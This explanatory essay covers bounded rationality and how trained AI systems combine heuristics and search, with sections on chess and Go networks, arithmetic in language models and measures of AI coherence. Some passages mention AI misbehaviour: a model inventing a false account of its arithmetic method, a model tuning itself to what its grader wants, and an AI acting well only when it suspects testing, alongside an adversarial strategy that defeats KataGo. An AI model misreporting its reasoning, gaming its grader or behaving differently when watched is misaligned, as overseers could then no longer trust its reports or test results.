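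This removes the paradox, because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Judging the booking to be a mistake is of little use as advice beforehand, since the traveller could have avoided it only by using a procedure that would leave her worse off on average. The judgment is useful afterwards because it explains why she should switch if she learns about the better room without extra effort. Thorstad agrees that procedures deserve at least as much attention as the choices they lead to.

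### Which part of the agent is approximating what?

We can't say how close an agent is to the ideal without knowing which parts of it count as its beliefs and preferences. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that this can be very hard to determine, even with full knowledge of how the agent behaves.

Her example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles after noticing that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar but less tasty. An ideal reasoner wouldn't switch, because adding an option it doesn't want can't reverse its preference between two others.

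One explanation, from work by Andrew Howes and colleagues, is that the diner has a fixed ranking of the dishes but can only consult it imperfectly. Seeing that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than something similar is a hint that they rank high. Aronowitz adapts another explanation from Thomas Icard, in which there is no hidden ranking. The diner's preferences are just tendencies to favour one dish or another in a given situation. The two models use the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but they disagree about how the diner falls short:

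| | Hidden ranking | Tendencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences unaffected by unwanted options | Yes | No |
| Choices always reflect preferences | No | Yes |

Aronowitz sees no obvious way to decide which of these diners is closer to the ideal. Decision theory can't settle which model is right, because it specifies what an ideal agent chooses, not how the agent works inside. Brain scans may not settle it either, unless someone first explains what a preference would look like in the brain. The hidden ranking is the simpler explanation if behaviour is very consistent, and the tendencies are simpler if behaviour is very erratic, but people seem to be somewhere in between.

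The ticket buyer's purchases don't reveal whether it puts the probability at 60% and keeps a ten-cent margin or puts it at 50% and keeps none. But if it wants the same margin when it sells, it will require at least 70 cents in the first case and accept 50 in the second. No such test can separate Aronowitz's two models, because they agree about every choice.

Another difficulty is that comparing a person with an ideal counterpart only makes sense if both have the same information. Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that they sometimes cannot. For instance, a person may know that they often make mistakes in arithmetic, but a perfect reasoner could not correctly believe this about itself.

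### Laws and tools

In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a distinction that could let people keep the ideal as a standard without having to imitate it. He contrasts people who treat methods of reasoning as tools for different situations with people who look for laws about which answers or actions are best. A law can hold even if no practical method finds the best option. His example is the triangle inequality, which means that the straight path from A to C is never longer than a path that goes through B. This is true in any ordinary maze, although knowing it isn't enough to find the way out.

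Laws and tools serve different purposes. Expected utility explains why 58 cents is a bad price for the ticket, while the ten-cent margin is a tool that stops a mistaken agent from paying it. Bounded optimality uses both, since expected utility is the standard for judging programs but the best program may be a heuristic. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* notes that people can also use Bayes' theorem as just a tool, applying it where it helps without treating it as a standard for all reasoning.

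The distinction resolves much of the dispute about heuristics. Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge take-the-best by its accuracy on new cases, which defenders of the ideal also care about. They explain its success through bias and variance, which are concepts from probability theory. Both sides can agree that a simple heuristic is sometimes more accurate.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, writes that researchers on bounded rationality can accept standards such as accuracy but usually hesitate to accept coherence as one. Karlan quotes Chase, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who wrote in 1998 that rationality is for reaching real-world goals and not necessarily for conforming to such norms. On this view, breaking a law of probability isn't a mistake in itself.

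The rain example supports part of each position. If it rains, someone with the incoherent beliefs 0.7 and 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.34, whereas someone with the coherent beliefs 0.3 and 0.7 has 0.98. Coherence is therefore a poor way to rank people. But the incoherent person could have held beliefs that were more accurate whether or not it rained, so incoherence is a flaw even by the standard of accuracy, though it may not be worth the effort of correcting.

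Thorstad suggests a kind of standard that both camps might accept. One can apply a rule such as "use the most accurate method available to you" directly to a limited agent, instead of describing a perfect reasoner and asking how much of that perfection to demand. Under this rule, the agent is still at fault for flaws it could avoid, but not for failing to do calculations beyond its abilities.

Large worlds, where nobody can list the possible outcomes, remain a problem for this compromise. Expected utility doesn't rank the options there, and there may be no fact about which method is the most accurate on average. In such cases, Gigerenzer rejects expected utility both as a procedure and as a standard for judging choices. Yudkowsky's distinction doesn't resolve that objection, because it only works if there is a law to apply. Defenders of the ideal can still criticise a choice that is worse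 than another in every situation they can think of, but this settles far fewer cases than a full ranking would.

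## Do trained AI systems contain general procedures or collections of rules?

Trained AI systems contain both general procedures and collections of rules, sometimes in the same network. Researchers have found that one chess network looks ahead to future moves, and that some language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules. The chess network has also learned to favor safe moves, which sometimes overrides a winning move that its earlier layers found. The strongest systems of late 2026 reason at length before answering, and in some fields a separate program can check the result. They can therefore do much more than the rules stored in a network would allow.

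### Computing an answer or storing it

Memorising the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers would take 810,000 entries. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Most people doing column addition recall that 7 + 6 is 13 instead of counting, so one system can use both a general procedure and stored answers on the same problem.

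AI programs often search for an answer by listing possible actions, working out where each could lead, and picking the best. The alternative is to train a neural network on many solved cases so that it can respond to a new one immediately. Researchers call this amortisation, because most of the computation happens once, during training. The network can respond well to cases it wasn't trained on if what it learned carries over to them.

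### Board games with and without search

Board games are the clearest case because researchers can switch off a program's search and see how well its network plays alone. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, has a network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to explore, and the estimates to judge the resulting positions.

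With search, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The network's first choice of move, without search, had a rating of 3,055. A player who is d points ahead should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000. It was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search.

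Training gradually turns search into stored responses. The program plays against itself using search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will select. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison in chess, with AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero:

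| Program | Network's first choice | Best-rated position after one move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the formula above, AlphaZero with search should score 98% against its network's first choices, and Leela 96%.

They also trained a network to imitate search. Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, scored 15.3 billion possible moves from 10 million human games, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. The network learned to predict these scores. When it plays, it predicts a score for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without considering any replies. It reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament, while Stockfish reached 2711 with the thinking time it had used for the scoring. In fast online games against people, the network reached a grandmaster-level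 rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and it can't have memorised most of them because only about 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data.

Stockfish scores every forced win as 100%, so a win in three moves looks no better than a win in five. Because this network has no plan, it sometimes switched back and forth between ways of winning without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all looked almost certain to win.

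### A chess network that looks ahead

A network with many layers could learn to look ahead internally, so some search may remain even when the outside search is switched off. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions.

In one chess puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. To test this, researchers made a small change to each of 22,500 puzzle positions, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal state for one square, at one layer, with the state from the altered position. If this makes the network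 much less likely to choose the right move, it was using information stored on that square.

Replacing the network's internal state for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most important other square, excluding the first move's own square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple program could also predict the player's second move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy.

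Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so their result doesn't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

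### When learned caution overrides look-ahead

A network can rank the right move first at an intermediate layer and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles lead to a forced checkmate. The network also showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. In 63% of the puzzles, the right move was still ranked first going into the network's last block of computation.

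The right move in these puzzles was usually a sacrifice, but the network mostly played a quiet move instead, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected it had learned to prefer safe moves. When they adjusted its internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. But with the same adjustment, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Part of the adjustment's effect may therefore come from making the network play more boldly, which helps on puzzles because they often require a sacrifice, rather than from undoing an override.

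The training goal doesn't seem to be the problem. The network learns to match the results of search, and search on these puzzles gave the right move 93% of the weight on average. Such positions are probably very rare in the games the network learned from. Caution works well in those games but badly in the puzzles, as ecological rationality would predict.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they examined a position in which the queen can give checkmate immediately. The network assigned a probability of 28.8% to the checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They concluded that it gave too much weight to the defensive role of one of its pawns. They also found that the network evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel, along separate pathways, whereas an ordinary search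 program works through a tree of moves step by step.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic without a step-by-step procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction problem is between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output any number in that range.

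A few rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a second rule favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and only 158 fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule should apply, and by less on other problems. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant rules, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Unlike take-the-best, these heuristics are learned patterns that nobody designed to ignore information.

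In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar finding in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

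This example also shows that there is no sharp line between a bag of rules and a procedure. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If both parts worked for numbers of any size, we would call the combination an algorithm. Models that read each digit separately may do arithmetic differently from the ones Nikankin and colleagues studied, which read numbers up to a certain size as single symbols and so can't easily work digit by digit.

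The same Anthropic study also found planning in the model. When the model had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So a model can use separate rules of thumb for addition and still plan the end of a line before writing it.

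### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model could make accurate predictions without learning the law behind them. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The network predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. A program that looked for a formula behind the force predictions found a different one for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass.

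Something similar happened with the board game Othello. A model originally trained to predict the next move was then trained to reconstruct the board. It often got some squares wrong but still ended up with the right set of legal moves. It had learned enough about the board for its original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the result for orbits depends on how the researchers set up the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which ones were close together in space, and it did this poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. By Newton's laws, two positions are nearly enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short:

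next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

They then measured how well they could read the force, or the shape of the orbit, from the network's internal state, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the force, as in Newton's physics, when given two positions, but represented the ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's earlier description of the planets, when given 100. The ellipse version predicted later positions more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. Kepler's description is also a compact general rule, so failing to learn Newton's law doesn't mean a network has learned only a collection of special cases.

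This corrects the broader conclusion that networks of this kind can't learn the law, but it doesn't fully address the original test. In the newer data, all planets orbit the same sun, so the force depends only on a planet's position, which the network receives directly. Being able to read something off a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether theirs could apply the law to a new task.

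*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. It tested models that learned chess from lists of moves, and whose approximate picture of the board can be read off. If a model chose its moves using that approximate board, then any move that an attack caused it to make that was illegal on the actual board should still be legal on the approximate one. In one type of attack, fewer than half of the illegal moves were legal on the approximate board in 22 of 24 combinations of training data and method.

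### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A network can play well in millions of games and still fail badly in an unusual position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversarial program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it loses to amateurs.

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about this research, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps predicting with high confidence that it will win, even when it is too late to save the ring. People can learn the trick and can easily learn to defend against it.

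Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested ways to fix this. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. Both methods worked well against the attacks the defender had trained on. They then trained new attackers:

| Defence | Positions KataGo examines per move | New attacker wins |
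|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | 512 | 91% |
| The same, in a later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move. Changing the type of network did not stop the attack, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs that lose to it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself never faces an opponent that exploits its weakness.

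More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A search usually stops before the end of the game and uses the network to evaluate the position it has reached. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search will repeat the error unless it goes far enough ahead to reach the capture. KataGo has lost this way even when searching 10 million positions for a move.

### Should people build the rules in?

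Many AI researchers think people should let training find the rules. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning. His examples included chess and Go. Sutton argues against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, which is compatible with networks learning their own heuristics. Human knowledge can also help in training. Ruoss and colleagues mention that the network that evaluates positions in Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier version of the program that used human chess rules.

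A research group at Bielefeld University is taking the opposite approach and wants to build AI systems from heuristics such as tallying, which would make their decisions easier to explain. The university's *Robust Decision Heuristics for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* criticises current AI methods as resource-hungry, opaque and not designed for changing environments. Gigerenzer, Şimşek, Katsikopoulos and the roboticist Mohan Sridharan lead the group, which will run until August 2028.

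One example is a simulated household assistant by Fu and Sridharan. If someone asks for "a fruit" and several are available, it scores each by how well it fits the request, whether it has come up recently, and how much this person tends to like it. If the scores don't single out one item, it asks the person. When there are no oranges left, someone who often eats them in the afternoon might get an apple instead of chips. In their tests, the assistant outperformed systems built on large language models.

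The language model in these tests was GPT-5.1, which is about a year old. The task also suits simple rules, because the assistant has only a short history of each person to learn from. Sutton's examples are mostly problems where researchers could generate or collect enormous amounts of data, so the two approaches may suit different problems.

### What the strongest systems can do now

AI systems can now solve famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. For example, they have produced proofs for some problems that Paul Erdős left open. If nobody had found a proof before, the model can't have memorised one.

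This is partly because a reasoning model does more than give its first response. Sandmann and colleagues describe its language model as guiding a search through chains of thought, much as Leela's network guides a search through moves. Training then reinforces the chains that lead to verified answers, so the results of long reasoning become part of the model's first response to later problems.

Outside checking makes this much more powerful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof in each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker accepts only correct proofs. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

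1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. The proof checker Lean can play this role in mathematics. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

If the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong proofs, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong, because there are 99 wrong attempts for every correct one. This resembles the optimiser's curse, since a search through many attempts will also find wrong ones that the checker accepts. Most kinds of work have no checker as strict as Lean. Language models can grade work in other fields, but they are less reliable because they tend to favour their own output.

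## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

AI systems have become more consistent in some ways as they have become more capable, but not in others. They can work towards an aim for longer, and many newer models' choices between gambles depend less on how the question is worded. But larger models' mistakes are not reliably more alike from one attempt to the next than those of smaller models.

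Researchers have used the word "coherence" for three different properties, which has caused a lot of confusion. If an AI assistant that books trips sends its user to the same wrong airport every time, its errors are consistent. If it prefers trains to planes, planes to buses and buses to trains, its preferences are incoherent, because no utility function can rank the three that way. The third property is how well it keeps a three-week trip within budget from the first booking to the last. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others.

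### Ranking animals, companies and machines

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists to rank 60 things, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five ranked them by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well a single fixed utility function explains a thing's behaviour, and also as not being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, the more intelligent the first group judged a thing to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

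This is weak evidence because there were only 11 raters and the six who judged coherence often disagreed with each other. Sohl-Dickstein also mentioned that people may have trouble understanding the aims of intelligent things, which would make those things look less coherent than they are.

### Measuring how much errors vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. In the earlier discussion of simple rules, variance came from training a method on different samples. Here the trained model stays the same, and variance comes from its different attempts at a question. They then calculated

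error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

with the variance and the total error each added up over all questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means that its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For example, suppose a model's code has to pass 100 tests. If it passes a test with probability p, its expected error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table compares three invented models.

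| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes each test 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| B: passes each test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| C: always passes 60 tests and always fails 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |

Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes rather than how many, so Model B scores highest even though it makes one fortieth as many errors as the other two models and has much less variance than Model A.

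### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, which were current in mid-2025. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model itself would behave.

Error-incoherence was higher on all of these tasks when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

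Models reason longer on hard questions, so any link between reasoning length and error-incoherence may be due to difficulty. To check this, the researchers divided the attempts at each science question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The same pattern appeared with the number of actions in the software tasks.

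Setting a higher limit on reasoning, by contrast, made answers more accurate, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. It therefore seems more likely that a model reasons longer on attempts where it is unsure than that long reasoning itself makes answers erratic.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

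In a more artificial test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts is one remedy, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. With eight attempts, model A's variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.03 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. This works for answering questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

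### Objections and revisions

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. Critics thought this conclusion went far beyond the evidence.

One of their objections is that a nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent, as model B does. An AI capable of taking over the world could get the same score because of a few random slips. The researchers replied that the score was never meant to measure the number of errors. They also argued that inconsistent errors are safer, since a model that departs from its training would then not pursue the same unwanted aim every time. They added that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, which the measure would count as bias. But this holds only if the AI acts on its goal during the tests. If it behaves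 well whenever it suspects it is being tested, its test errors reveal little about what it would do elsewhere.

Some critics also argued that the link with length is trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and therefore more variance. But more mistakes don't always mean higher error-incoherence. In the pass/fail example, error-incoherence equals the pass rate when all tests are equally hard, so it falls as the tests get harder.

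A better objection is that a short argument may support only one answer to a question, while longer arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, so the cause of the well-established link between length and varied answers remains uncertain.

The small networks are also a poor example of an AI with the wrong goal. Their bias came from a lack of ability, since nothing in their training steered them towards a different goal.

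Hägele and colleagues revised both the paper and the accompanying blog post. They began using the term "error-incoherence" to make clear that they had studied only one kind of coherence, and they now describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". That description is fair, because making models larger did not reliably make their errors more or less alike.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

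Newer models still make inconsistent errors, even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

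Some drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors gets four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of the groups and never failed the others, its score would stay at 97% however often it tried. The top five models got at least one right answer in every group, so their failures came from using an ability inconsistently rather than lacking it.

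More capable models did better on this test. The gap between the share of groups a model solved at least once and the share it solved consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent. These numbers probably exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text.

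Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Of the problems the median model solved in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording. Of the problems it originally got wrong, it solved 64% in at least one other wording.

### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

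Preference coherence requires a different kind of test, because a preference has no right answer to compare it with. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting the pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose A over B with probability

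P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A is one unit better than B and both variances are 1, the model should choose A 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and contained fewer cycles like the one with trains, planes and buses. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

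The fit is good evidence that the answers form a ranking, but it doesn't show where the ranking comes from. A model could produce one by predicting what people usually say. A habit can also look like a preference. A model that always picks the option it sees first will appear exactly indifferent between all outcomes once researchers combine its answers from both orderings of the options.

A model can also repeat its answers reliably and still be incoherent. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gives the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, but contradicts itself on opposing personality statements about 21% of the time. Both rates are higher than those for people.

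*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with gambles. In one test, the model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers estimated how large the sure amount had to be for the model to take it. Because the sure amounts rose one token at a time, this estimate is about 9.5 for a model that maximises expected tokens.

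| Model | Switching point |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 |

Newer models also changed their answers less when the researchers changed the format of the question. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, reversing the order of the options made no difference. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, so greater capability doesn't guarantee greater stability. Its switching point moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

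Mikaelson and colleagues think that most newer models calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Earlier models came closer to the expected value when they were shown all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

The models don't always maximise expected value. In another test, all four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of a gamble's average payoff for certainty when that average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. A utility function can't easily describe choices that change with the order of the options, but it can describe this growing caution, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has millions.

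In realistic scenarios, following a simple rule could produce choices as stable as those based on a calculation. When a result below some threshold would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, models chose cautiously, and rewording hardly changed their choices. The researchers suggest that these models treat the threshold as something they must never cross. Choices were much less stable when a low result just meant less of something, such as revenue. A heuristic bundle (an agent whose behaviour comes from many context-specific rules) could therefore look very consistent when one of its rules clearly applies.

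### Keeping to an aim over a long task

In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR introduced a measure of the length of task that AI agents can complete. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated the task length, in human time, at which a given model succeeds half of the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached nearly an hour. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

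Half of the time is a low standard, however. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks, then:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

Agents that notice and fix their mistakes can do better than this at long tasks, so correcting errors may matter as much as avoiding them.

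The growth in task length is compatible with the findings on error incoherence, because an agent that makes fewer errors overall can finish longer tasks even if its remaining errors are more random.

A model can also finish a task without doing it well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt. These results measure the quality of the work, not how long a model can keep to an aim.

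### Which of these would reveal a stable goal?

Steady pursuit of an aim over a long task bears most directly on whether an AI has a stable goal, because an agent that keeps losing track of its aim can't pursue it for long. But the aim usually comes from the user. An agent that improves one company's software on Monday and a rival's on Tuesday may pursue both aims steadily, but neither has to be the agent's own goal. An aim that persists when the instructions change, such as getting more computing power whatever the task, would be stronger evidence of a stable goal.

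Preference coherence can help show whether an AI ranks outcomes the same way across situations, but the gambling tests give some reason for doubt. In a scenario about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence telling the model its goal. GPT-5.6 also made the same choices whether its tokens had no use, determined how many processors it would get, or determined how researchers would steer its later behaviour. It seems more likely that it was just doing the arithmetic in the question than that it valued all of these in proportion to the number of tokens.

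Error-incoherence is the weakest evidence about goals. A program that answers "A" to every question has an error-incoherence of 0 but no goal. An agent with a fixed goal may also have high error-incoherence, because it may fail in a different way each time it tries to reach that goal.

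## Would pressure to perform turn a collection of heuristics into a utility maximiser?

Pressure to perform pushes a system to remove inconsistencies that hurt its performance, and it can favour strategies that work across many tasks. It need not produce a utility maximiser, because a few extra rules can often prevent the same losses with less effort than a complete ranking of outcomes. But in one training run at OpenAI, later versions of a model became more responsive to a single general consideration, their estimate of what the grader of their work wanted.

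### How a simple rule can lose money

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains how inconsistent preferences can lead someone to pay for ending up where they started. In the book's opening story, set in 1955, a dean takes $20 from an academic each time she switches to a contract she likes better. There are three contracts:

| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
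| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Suppose she goes by salary if the salaries differ by more than $900, and by rank otherwise. She then prefers A to B and B to C because of rank, but C to A because of salary. Starting with A, she pays $20 to switch to C, $20 to switch to B and $20 to switch back to A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can run this money pump again.

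Like take-the-best, her rule is a heuristic that decides by a single cue. But take-the-best can't produce such a cycle with yes/no cues, because a fixed order of cues ranks all the options, as alphabetical order ranks words. Tallying can't either, because it ranks options by their counts. Her cycle comes from the $900 threshold. A bundle of heuristics could also produce cycles if it used different rules for different pairs of options.

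Someone who foresees all three offers can avoid this pump. The academic knows that she would pay for A if she held B, so switching from C to B would mean ending up with A. She prefers C to A, so she stops at C.

However, the dean can exploit her foresight with a different sequence. The dean first offers her A for $20. If she refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if she refuses that too, she can choose between A and C for free. She knows she would pick C at the end, so she would accept B when offered it. Since she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, she pays for A, although she could have had it for free by refusing twice. To avoid the loss, she would have to plan to take A at the end and stick to that plan even though she would then rather have C.

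### From four axioms to a utility function

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern covers preferences between options that can include gambles. It has four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
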